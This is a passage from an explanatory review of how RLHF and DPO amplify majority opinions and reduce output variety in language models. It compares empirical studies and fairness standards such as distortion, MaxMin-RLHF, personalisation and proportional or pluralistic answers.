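The difference matters for the theorem. Suppose 60 percent of the public supports a policy. A model amplifies the majority if it supports the policy in far more than 60 percent of replies. A model that supports it in 60 percent of replies, but always in the same words, has lost variety but still represents public opinion exactly. A model that opposes it in every reply expresses only the minority view.

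A distance score is often the same for a model that exaggerates the majority view and one that favors the minority view. If 60 percent of the public supports a policy, a model that supports it 100 percent of the time and one that supports it 20 percent of the time are both 40 points from the public. Distance scores can also be high for a model that guesses. On this question, a coin toss has an alignment of 0.9 and a model that always sides with the majority has 0.6. That may be why ada, the smaller of the two untuned OpenAI models, had the highest alignment of all nine models with every ideological group.

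### Reading off a model's opinion

The theorem is about how often a model gives each answer in ordinary use. The probabilities a model assigns to the lettered options in a survey question are a quick proxy for this, but people seldom ask a chatbot to pick a letter, and the order of the options can change the result. The multiple-choice format also discourages hedging. Refusal rates in the Pew test were as low as 1 to 2 percent, even though developers encourage their models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

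Researchers can instead sample free-text replies and sort them by opinion, or ask the model to estimate how the public would answer. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Emulate or Estimate?* on three pairs of open models, each consisting of a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and its post-trained version. They used 59 four-option questions on the economy from a 2019 Pew survey. For the free-text replies, the models played survey participants and answered in their own words, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's options.

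The table shows the *total variation distance* from people's real answers, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match them. The figures are averages over the general public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

| Model | Sampled replies, base | Sampled replies, post-trained | Stated estimate, base | Stated estimate, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
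| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Post-training made the sampled replies much less like the public's and made the stated estimates slightly better in two of the three pairs. The base models were a weak baseline, since an even split between the four options would score 0.27. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety, but those models' replies were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, measured by shared word pairs.

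A stated estimate measures how well a model can describe people's opinions, but it is weak evidence of how the model itself answers, since a model can report a 60–40 split and then take the same side in every reply. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap in GPT-4o on 100 Pew questions. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, the distance between its pooled answers and the public's was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when it was asked once for the public's distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases.

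Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared three methods on three surveys: asking a model for stated estimates, sampling its answers to a repeated question, and sampling its answers to paraphrases of the question. For the most capable model in each of five families, alignment with the public averaged 80 percent with stated estimates and 64 percent with either kind of sampling. But they drew only five answers per question. With so few, even a model that split 60–40 exactly as the public does would miss by 17 points on average, so small samples account for part of the gap. The smallest of the five models, OLMo-2 7B, did about equally well with all three methods.

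Comparisons between models are hard to interpret when they mix the methods. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning improved the match to human answers by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale for questions on which people largely agreed, but worsened it for those on which they were most divided. The effect reversed at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two answers means a split of roughly 76–24.

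A model that always gave the most popular answer would produce this pattern, because its error would be 5 percentage points on a question that split people 95–5 and 45 points on one that split them 55–45. However, Hu and colleagues used option probabilities for the base models and stated estimates for the tuned ones. Their result therefore suggests that tuned models underestimate disagreement, but it does not show which opinions those models would express.

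Many of these tests also ask the model to play a survey respondent, which is different from asking it directly, "What is the best way to reduce income inequality?" A model may imitate the public badly and still give balanced answers in its own voice, or the reverse.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

The theorem covers only preference training, so a fair test has to separate that stage from supervised fine-tuning, which involves no votes. Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, and several research groups have used these copies.

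Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, used the World Values Survey, an international poll on values and beliefs. Models read a roughly 60-word description of a respondent and predicted that person's answer to a survey question. The test covered 10,000 answers to six questions in 12 countries. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means that both were equally spread out. Jang and colleagues asked models to choose at random with given probabilities, such as A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and measured the total variation distance between the requested distribution and the distribution of the models' choices. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for one-word examples of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and measured the entropy of the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in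 *Verbalized Sampling*, had models continue poems and measured how much the continuations differed in meaning.

| Test | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, spread of survey answers (Ziaei) | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 70B, variety of poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 45% | 21% | 11% | – |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
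| OLMo-2, distance from the requested probabilities (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety in the first three rows. In the last row, where a higher number is worse, fine-tuning and DPO worsened the score by about the same amount. Collapse can also occur without preference training. Jang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, and its distance from the requested probabilities rose from 0.20 to 0.45.

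The stage at which models lose variety differs even within a model family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares a "Think" version, which loses most of its variety in fine-tuning, with an "Instruct" version, which loses most in DPO. DPO has little effect on the Think version's variety because little remains after fine-tuning. Some models start out too varied, such as the base model in Ziaei's test (1.22). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* likewise finds that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can vary more than people's do.

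Part of the fall during fine-tuning is harmless. A base model often rambles or fails to answer, and Parikh notes that some of the change comes from learning to answer at all. To get around this, he compared the probabilities OLMo 3.1 gave to a short list of popular answers. In 68 percent of categories, the base model already gave the highest probability to the answer most common among 105 models. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the answer's average share of the probability from 44 to 58 percent. So fine-tuning mostly strengthened preferences the base model had already learned from text.

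The flat result for DPO in Ziaei's test is weaker evidence against the theorem than it looks, because Ziaei used only the model's most probable answer. If DPO widened an answer's lead from 60–40 to 98–2, that answer would still be the most probable, so the test would show no change.

A further experiment by Ziaei is closer to the situation the theorem describes. Ziaei trained the Tulu DPO model again, using DPO on people's answers to other questions in the World Values Survey. Each training pair contrasted a respondent's answer with a different answer to the same question from a demographically different person. The resulting model predicted 57.9 percent of answers correctly on the six test questions. Sampling answers at a temperature of 1, instead of taking the most probable one, changed only 3.7 percent of the predictions. The model must therefore have given its top answer about 96 percent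 of the probability on average, although people gave that answer only 58 percent of the time. With accurate probabilities, about 42 percent of the predictions would have changed.

The theorem predicts this kind of exaggeration. But Ziaei reports no such temperature test for the model before this extra round of training, so it may already have been just as overconfident. A cleaner comparison uses the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. Ziaei trained one copy on the survey by supervised fine-tuning and another by DPO. Both were 53 percent accurate. The DPO copy's answers had slightly less spread, at 0.62 of the human level against 0.68 for the supervised copy, but the uncertainty in each figure is larger than the difference.

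*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracks reward margins during DPO training, separating test pairs in which the preferred answer expresses the most common view from those in which it expresses the least common one. As training proceeds, the margin of the preferred answer over the rejected one grows for majority pairs, while for minority pairs it is negative and keeps falling. A perfect fit to the votes would produce the same pattern, since the correct margin after an 80–20 vote is 1.39 for a majority pair and −1.39 for a minority pair. Amplification comes from dividing these margins by β to get the policy's log-odds, so the margins alone are not evidence of it.

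A decisive experiment would vary β and compare the trained policy with a known vote by real people. None of these studies did both. Slocum and colleagues varied the entropy weight in their political-statement test but had no public opinion data for comparison. The colour experiment on proportional shares had known shares but only simulated voters.

### Whose answer the model settles on

Parikh's census gives the clearest case of models concentrating on an answer that most people would not give. He compared the 105 models with American students in an older study who had listed examples of each category, counting only each student's first example. The models were more concentrated than the students in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the students'. For example, "oak" made up 95 percent of the models' trees and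 31 percent of the students'.

Yet the models often agreed on a different answer from the students. In the 14 categories with full data, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, and the winning answer matched the students' most common one in only five. Asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models named it in 2 of 820 replies. The students gave the first answer they thought of, which doesn't show what they would prefer a chatbot to say. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model's most common answer is also the public's.

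Ziaei's accuracy figures allow a rough check of whether Tulu's general post-training pushed it towards the most common opinions. Predicting the most common answer to each question for every respondent would be right 52.6 percent of the time, so a push towards those answers should have moved Tulu's accuracy towards that figure. Accuracy rose from 50.3 to 51.2 percent during fine-tuning but fell to 49.7 percent during DPO.

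DPO on the survey itself, using people's own answers to similar questions, raised accuracy to 57.9 percent. This is higher than always giving the most common answer overall would score, so the model had learned something about which answers prevail in which groups. The spread of its answers fell to half the human level, and to 11 percent of that level for Nigeria, so this model did concentrate on the answers that people in each group tend to give.

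In another sign of this, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that their post-trained models exaggerated the differences of opinion between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to roughly twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent. Suppose 60 percent of one party and 40 percent of the other agree with a statement. The real gap is 20 points, but a model that always gave each party's majority view would show a gap of 100. Even mild amplification of each group's majority view would double the gap. A stereotype learned from text would also double it, and the test results don't show which is the cause.

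The theorem also concerns the majority of raters, whose views may differ from the public's. Suppose 80 percent of raters favour a view that 60 percent of the public rejects. At β = 0.1, and with a starting model evenly split on the question, training would produce that view almost every time. Compared with a public survey, the model would then greatly over-represent a minority, even though training had worked as the theorem predicts.

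Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's early models. Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups whose opinions those models matched best resemble the contractors who rated InstructGPT. Those contractors were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. They add that the raters for OpenAI's production models are unknown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models and lists the workers' demographics as an open question. Companies keep this work private, so outsiders cannot check whether a model's behaviour matches the instructions given to its raters, let alone the raters' votes.

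### A taste for familiar text

Raters may prefer an answer partly because it sounds familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias* and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α measures how strongly raters favour text that a base model finds likely. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

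If several answers are equally useful, training with unbiased raters would keep the starting model's mix of answers. Typicality bias in the raters makes training raise the starting probabilities to a power above 1, which increases the share of the answer that was already most likely.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers on several qualities. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5. Some of this apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for good writing, because predictable text may also be clearer, even when two answers are equally correct.

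These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they cannot be used directly in the exponent for a whole answer. To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose two answers are equally useful, but the tokens in one are each about 10 percent more probable than those in the other. If α is 0.57 in Bradley–Terry units, the reward gap is 0.057, which corresponds to a vote of 51.4 to 48.6. Training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the more familiar answer by 1.8, and training at β = 0.01 multiplies them by about 300.

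Typicality bias gives familiar text a slight majority of the votes, and under the theorem a small β magnifies that majority. This favors the view with the more conventional wording, whatever people think of the view itself. But the bias acts through raters' choices, so it cannot explain variety lost before anyone votes, as in supervised fine-tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' own poetry test, that stage reduced variety more than twice as much as DPO did.

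Prompting can recover much of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with a probability. With this prompt, the variety of Tulu's poems after DPO was about 30 percent, compared with 11 percent for the ordinary prompt, which asks for a single answer. But the recovered mix may not match public opinion. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for naming each of the 50 US states closely followed how often the names appear in a large collection of training text.

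### Similar answers from different developers

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined replies to about 26,000 open-ended prompts and found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers. Since developers use different raters, a shared cause may explain this similarity better than any one group's ratings.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of that evidence. The original comparison used replies to unrelated prompts as its baseline, but two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a recipe, even if their writers have nothing else in common. They find that some similarity remains under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

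Parikh avoids this problem by counting only exact matches between one-word answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80 percent of the 105 models' answers. The leading answer was the most common word in general usage among those given in only 14 categories, so the models were not simply choosing common words. Reasoning before answering seems to make the answers more uniform. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

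Overlapping training text or training one model on another's output could produce such agreement. Majority amplification would also contribute. If one company's raters favour a view by 60–40 and another's by 80–20, then at β = 0.1 two models that started evenly split would give that view 98.3 and 99.9999 percent of the time. The 20-point difference between the raters shrinks to less than two points between the models. Amplification would be a less likely explanation if the models agreed but their raters leaned in opposite directions, but finding such a case would require the companies' voting data.

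Similarity between models also limits what later votes can reveal, because raters usually compare answers that models have written. If every candidate answer on income inequality recommends a higher minimum wage, nobody can vote for education and job training, and the reward model can't learn how many people would. A survey would then show that the trained model neglects education and job training, even though no rater had voted against them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) illustrates how the usual way of collecting preferences misses some of them, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset to help developers train models on a wider range.

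## One divisive question under rival standards of fairness

Whether a one-sided model is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. The standards are easier to compare if the inequality question has only two answers, a higher minimum wage (A) and wider access to education and job training (B). Suppose 55 percent of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other 45 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote 55–45.

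The *welfare* of an answer is the average value people place on it. For A it is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0, or 0.33. For B it is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1, or 0.725. The RLHF row below assumes that people vote for the answer they value more and that the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Standard | How often the model gives A | Average welfare | Welfare of the 55% | Welfare of the 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
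| The majority's answer | 100% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0 |
| RLHF at β = 0.1 | 88% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Proportional lottery | 55% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Highest average welfare | 0% | 0.725 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best for the worse-off group | 45% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Each user's own favourite | depends on the user | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1 |

The proportional lottery does better than RLHF here but much worse than always giving B. It chooses answers in proportion to population shares, regardless of how strong each person's preference is, so it gives A in most replies even though the people who prefer A would lose little by getting B.

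The table omits two options. The model could set out both views in one reply, or it could offer two replies and let the user choose. Offering two replies would also give everyone their favourite, for a welfare of 0.78 before subtracting the effort of reading both. The welfare of a single balanced reply depends on how much people value balance, which the vote between A and B does not measure.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names three ways for a model to represent diverse views. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does, which is the proportional lottery. *Steerable pluralism* means adopting a particular perspective when asked. *Overton pluralism* means presenting every reasonable answer, and is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

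### Votes without intensity

If the standard is average welfare, a developer has to know how strongly people feel, and comparisons do not show that. Suppose instead that the 55 percent value A at 1 and B at 0, while the 45 percent value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. The vote is still 55–45, but now A's average welfare is 0.775 and B's is 0.27. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem remains even when people choose partly at random, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its advantage in value.

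*Distortion* measures how much this ignorance can reduce welfare. It is the welfare of the best possible policy divided by the welfare of the policy a method learns, in the worst case over everything people might value. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half the achievable welfare.

Suppose there are two answers and people always vote for the one they value more. In the worst case, the people who get their way hardly care, while the others care a great deal. If the policy gives an answer with probability q, and only that answer has much value, the policy delivers a fraction q of the best possible welfare. Its distortion is therefore 1 divided by the smaller of its two probabilities. After an 80–20 vote, a proportional lottery has a distortion of 5, a coin toss 2, and the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 about a million. If a policy always gives the majority's answer, its distortion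 has no upper limit. These are extreme cases, but they give a reason to randomise that has nothing to do with representing a minority, which is that the votes don't show which answer matters more.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain milder results by assuming that each person votes with some randomness, following their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values x more than y by a gap g picks x with probability σ(ηg), where η measures how reliably votes follow values. (They call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) People who hardly care then vote almost at random, so the totals partly reflect how strongly people feel. In the main example with η = 10, a member of the 55 percent picks A only 73 percent of the time, while the 45 percent almost always pick B. B wins the vote 60–40, and A takes the lead only if η is above 23.

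Some loss remains however many votes a developer collects. Suppose η is 10, and about 4.8 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 95.2 percent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Each person in the minority cares a hundred times as much as each person in the majority but has only twenty times the influence, because a gap of 1 moves the probability of a vote 50 percentage points from even, while a gap of 0.01 moves it 2.5 points. Every pair of answers splits 50–50. With one comparison per person, the data can't distinguish the special answer from the rest, even though it provides five times as much welfare as any of them. If there are many answers, no method can do much better than choosing one at random.

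Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion a method cannot avoid in such cases is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

and that Nash learning never does worse than this. The proof uses the fact that no rival, not even the best policy, beats the Nash policy more than half the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate limits how far apart two policies' welfare can be. The guarantee holds with a KL penalty of any strength, if the comparison is with policies that stay equally close to the starting model.

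RLHF without a KL penalty gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most the square of the same expression and is close to η or higher when η is large.

| η | How often a person with a gap of 0.1 picks the better answer | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
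| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

So the guarantees are strong for hesitant voters and weak for firm ones. They are also largely unrelated to proportionality, since Nash learning has the best possible guarantee even though, without a penalty, it always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

### When RLHF goes badly wrong

Gölz and colleagues find that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in η when KL divergence is limited. Their example has three answers, a, b and c. Let η be 10, and suppose nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 3,000 values b at 1 and a and c at 0. Nearly all the comparisons that raters see include c, but the starting model hardly ever produces c and splits its replies between a and b.

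Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters always vote for it, so b gets a higher reward than a. Raters seldom compare a with b directly, so the majority's preference for a barely affects the fit. Training cannot make c common without moving the policy too far from the starting model, so it shifts probability from a to b instead. The policy ends up giving b, which is worthless to 2,999 people in 3,000 and produces about a three-hundredth of the welfare that a would.

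The example depends on raters seeing very different answers from those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues state this, and leave open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes up that case. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and it shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the original paper. They study RLHF with *reward clipping*, which caps extreme rewards. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to η · B, where B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model. When the frequencies match, the distortion grows in proportion to η, as it does for Nash learning.

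The two papers are therefore compatible. Because B is a logarithm, moderate mismatches do limited damage. An answer that is ten times as common in the data as in the model's replies contributes 2.3. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who ask raters to compare the model's own answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should be fairly close to the favourable case. Those who train on an older public dataset of other models' answers may be further from it.

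Neither result helps the minority in the opening example if people vote firmly, because "decent" means within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss, and that loss grows without bound as η increases.

### Protecting the worse-off group

Average welfare can also hide large differences between people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would think the first answer fairer. *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's values instead of adding them, favours the first answer. An egalitarian standard considers only the person who is worst off.

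*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the egalitarian standard into a training method. An algorithm sorts raters into groups with similar votes and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score. In the opening example, the resulting policy would give A 45 percent of the time, and both groups would have a welfare of 0.55. Compared with always giving B, the worse-off group gains 0.05, and average welfare falls from 0.725 to 0.55.

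In one experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for simulated raters, 80 percent of whom wanted positive reviews and 20 percent of whom wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A single review could satisfy both groups, so this is an easier case than a question on which one side must lose.

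A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. As the imbalance between the two groups grew to 10 to 1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70 to 42 percent, worse than guessing. For the same pair of groups, judged by the smaller group's standards, the policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the untrained model 60 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for ordinary RLHF on the 10-to-1 data. However, the MaxMin policy seems to have been trained on data from equally large groups, and ordinary RLHF scored 52 percent when the groups were equal. The test had only 50 prompts, so the remaining eight-point gap is a difference of about four prompts.

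Unequal group sizes are a problem for MaxMin-RLHF too. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the method served both groups roughly equally only once the minority reached about 20 percent. This happens because each group's reward model learns only from that group's votes. A small group's model is therefore inaccurate, and training then optimizes heavily for a poor estimate of what that group prefers.

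Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns common features from everyone's votes and learns only the weights on those features from each group's votes. The table shows the minority's average score under each method. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of raters | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
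|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing data between groups helps the smallest minorities most. On mathematics problems, MaxMin-RLHF does better once the minority reaches 15 percent, presumably because the minority then has enough votes for a separate reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave their groups some shared preferences. Both film-review groups cared about brevity, and both mathematics groups cared about correctness. A minority that disagrees with everyone else about everything would gain less from the majority's data.

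Another difficulty is that even unlimited comparisons would reveal only the gaps between a group's rewards, not their overall level, and the level determines which group counts as worst off. In the opening example, the fairest policy on this standard would give A only 9 percent of the time if the 55 percent valued both answers 0.4 higher, and 91 percent of the time if they valued both 0.5 lower, though nobody's vote would change in either case. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and address it by making an assumption about the form of the rewards. Any developer who uses this standard has to assume something about how one group's satisfaction compares with another's.

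### Fitting the answer to the user

All the policies so far give everyone the same lottery. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a chatbot with user accounts does not have to. If half of its users value only one answer and half value only the other, every fixed lottery has a welfare of ½, while a policy that uses each user's type to choose the answer has a welfare of 1.

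Groups overlap, which makes this harder than training one policy per group. A user may be young, rural and religious, and 20 such traits give about a million combinations, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues' method learns a lottery for each group and combines the lotteries of the groups each user belongs to. With one comparison per person, it guarantees every group the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees the whole population. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but covering a group one tenth the size takes ten times as many votes in total.

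They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore received about 93 percent of the welfare its best fixed lottery would have given it, up from 78 percent. The gain depends on how informative group membership is about people's preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it is uninformative, no method can improve on the population-wide guarantee.

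Bad guesses about the user can make personalisation worse than a fixed answer. In the opening example, a system that identifies each user's side correctly 80 percent of the time produces welfare of 0.68, below the 0.725 from always giving B. To match that, it must be right 89 percent of the time, because users in the 45 percent lose everything from a wrong guess, while those in the 55 percent lose very little.

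Personalisation may do harm even when the system guesses a user's opinion correctly. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. This matters little for coffee, but on the minimum wage, a model that tells each user what they already think gets the highest welfare in the table and may be the worst option for public debate. The welfare figures don't capture this effect because they treat people's current opinions as fixed and measure only how much people like the reply. Asking users to choose a perspective avoids the guessing, but Sorensen and colleagues caution that broad labels can reduce a group's views to a stereotype.

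### One reply with every view, or several replies

Overton pluralism avoids choosing between the sides, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people for answers and keeping those with a minimum level of support, or removing unreasonable ones by some other rule. In the full inequality survey, a threshold of 10 percent would keep all four answers, while a threshold of 12 percent would drop lower taxes on the wealthy. A view just below the threshold then disappears from every reply, much like a minority view under RLHF. Setting the threshold very low creates the opposite problem, false balance, in which a fringe claim appears next to a well-supported one as if the two had equal standing. To avoid this, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each view has.

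Stating how much support each view has is probably the best way to combine Overton pluralism with proportionality. A reply that says 55 percent of people favour a higher minimum wage and 10 percent favour tax cuts gives every reader the distribution that a lottery would reveal only over many conversations. Models also seem better suited to this than to a lottery, since in the previous section's tests they described public opinion more accurately than they reproduced it in sampled answers.

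Ordinary training may already push in this direction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports the view that Overton pluralism is compatible with current practice, because long replies tend to contain several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to cover several perspectives deliberately. But a one-word reply, a vote cast on a user's behalf or an action taken by an AI agent cannot include a second view.

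Offering several replies leaves the choice to the user. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) ask how well a model can do if it writes k replies and each user picks a favourite. They measure how often a user likes one of the k replies at least as much as a single reply from a rival policy, whichever rival that is. They prove that the best rate any method can guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50 percent with one reply, 67 percent with two, 75 percent with three and 90 percent with nine.

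The limit exists because a rival can imitate the model. If all k + 1 replies come from the same policy and no two are alike, each is equally likely to be the user's favourite, so the rival wins one time in k + 1. To reach the limit, Cai and Zheng train a policy through a game in which k + 1 players each try to produce the reply a user likes most. A player gains nothing by repeating what the others are likely to say, so the policy learns to vary its answers. At equilibrium, k independent replies from this policy achieve the guarantee.

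Drawing repeatedly from a policy trained to give one good reply does not reliably produce the minority's answer. After a 51–49 vote, ten replies from Nash learning without a penalty are ten copies of the majority's answer, and 49 percent of users would prefer a rival that gives the other answer. RLHF has nearly the same problem. In the inequality survey, ten draws from a proportional policy have a 65 percent chance of including lower taxes on the wealthy, while ten draws from the optimal RLHF policy at β = 0.1 have about a four in ten million chance.

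Cai and Zheng's guarantee is weak for small minorities. With k replies, it rules out ignoring an answer completely only if more than 1/(k + 1) of people rank that answer first. A universal basic income, which 15 percent rank first, needs six replies, and lower taxes on the wealthy, with 10 percent, needs ten. Few users would read ten replies. Cai and Zheng note that a smaller model could choose among them for the user, but the method then becomes a form of personalisation.

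### The case for proportional answers

One reason to want a proportional policy is that a model's answers can influence people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues cite studies in which opinionated advice from language models affected people's own judgements. Amplification could therefore enlarge the majority, which would lead to more amplification. Suppose that in each round 2 percent of people adopt whichever view the model gives them, and the developer then retrains the model on a new vote at β = 0.1. A 55 percent majority would grow to 70 percent in about 20 rounds. With a proportional policy, the majority would stay at 55 percent on average, because as many people would join each side as leave it. Nobody has measured these rates, and people also hear other opinions, but the direction of the effect follows from the two-answer theorem.

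The argument has two limits. Leaving public opinion unchanged would not be a merit if the public were badly informed, and a balanced reply would also avoid pushing people to one side.

*Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) emphasises fairness to minorities. Suppose 60 percent of raters dislike emojis and 40 percent enjoy them. If a developer settles each prompt separately by any standard voting rule, the 60 percent win every time. Peters would instead treat the prompts as a series of decisions and keep track of which raters have been getting their way. *Phragmén's rule*, devised for parliamentary elections in the 1890s, favours people who have won less often so far. It guarantees that if 30 percent of raters agree on at least one option in every decision, they will approve of at least 30 percent of the outcomes. In the emoji example, about 40 percent of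 prompts would get a label in favour of emojis.

Unlike a lottery, this approach does not depend on chance. But the two-answer theorem shows that proportional labels would not be enough. If nothing distinguishes the prompts with pro-emoji labels from the others, the reward model learns that emojis lose 60–40. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy then leaves them out 98.3 percent of the time. Peters says proportionality could go "missing" while developers fit the reward model or train the policy. He also notes that the method needs datasets that record which rater cast each vote.

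Proportionality also makes a model harder to capture. At β = 0.01, increasing an answer's share of the vote from 49 to 51 percent increases its share of the optimal policy's replies from 2 to 98 percent. A company or campaign that could recruit a few extra raters on a close question would therefore gain almost complete control of the replies. Under a proportional policy, it would raise that share by only two percentage points. Proportionality protects less well against small groups. A fanatical 3 percent could not win a majority vote, but a proportional policy would express their view in 3 percent of replies.

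### Objections to proportional answers

One objection to the 3 percent is that some of the views people hold are harmful. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributionally pluralistic model often repeats common opinions, harmful or not, and suggest first filtering them through a window of reasonable answers. The developer can then rescale the remaining shares. Removing the 10 percent answer from the inequality survey, for example, would leave the other three with 61, 22 and 17 percent. The filter excludes harmful views, but the developer, rather than the population, then decides which views get any share.

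Proportionality could be limited to matters of taste and value so that it doesn't apply to questions of fact, but the minimum wage question involves both values and facts. A model could present the evidence on how a higher minimum wage affects jobs in every reply and vary only the recommendation, according to different values. This would require votes that separate people's values from their factual beliefs, but ordinary comparisons combine the two. Peters lists what proportionality means for such mixed judgements as an open question.

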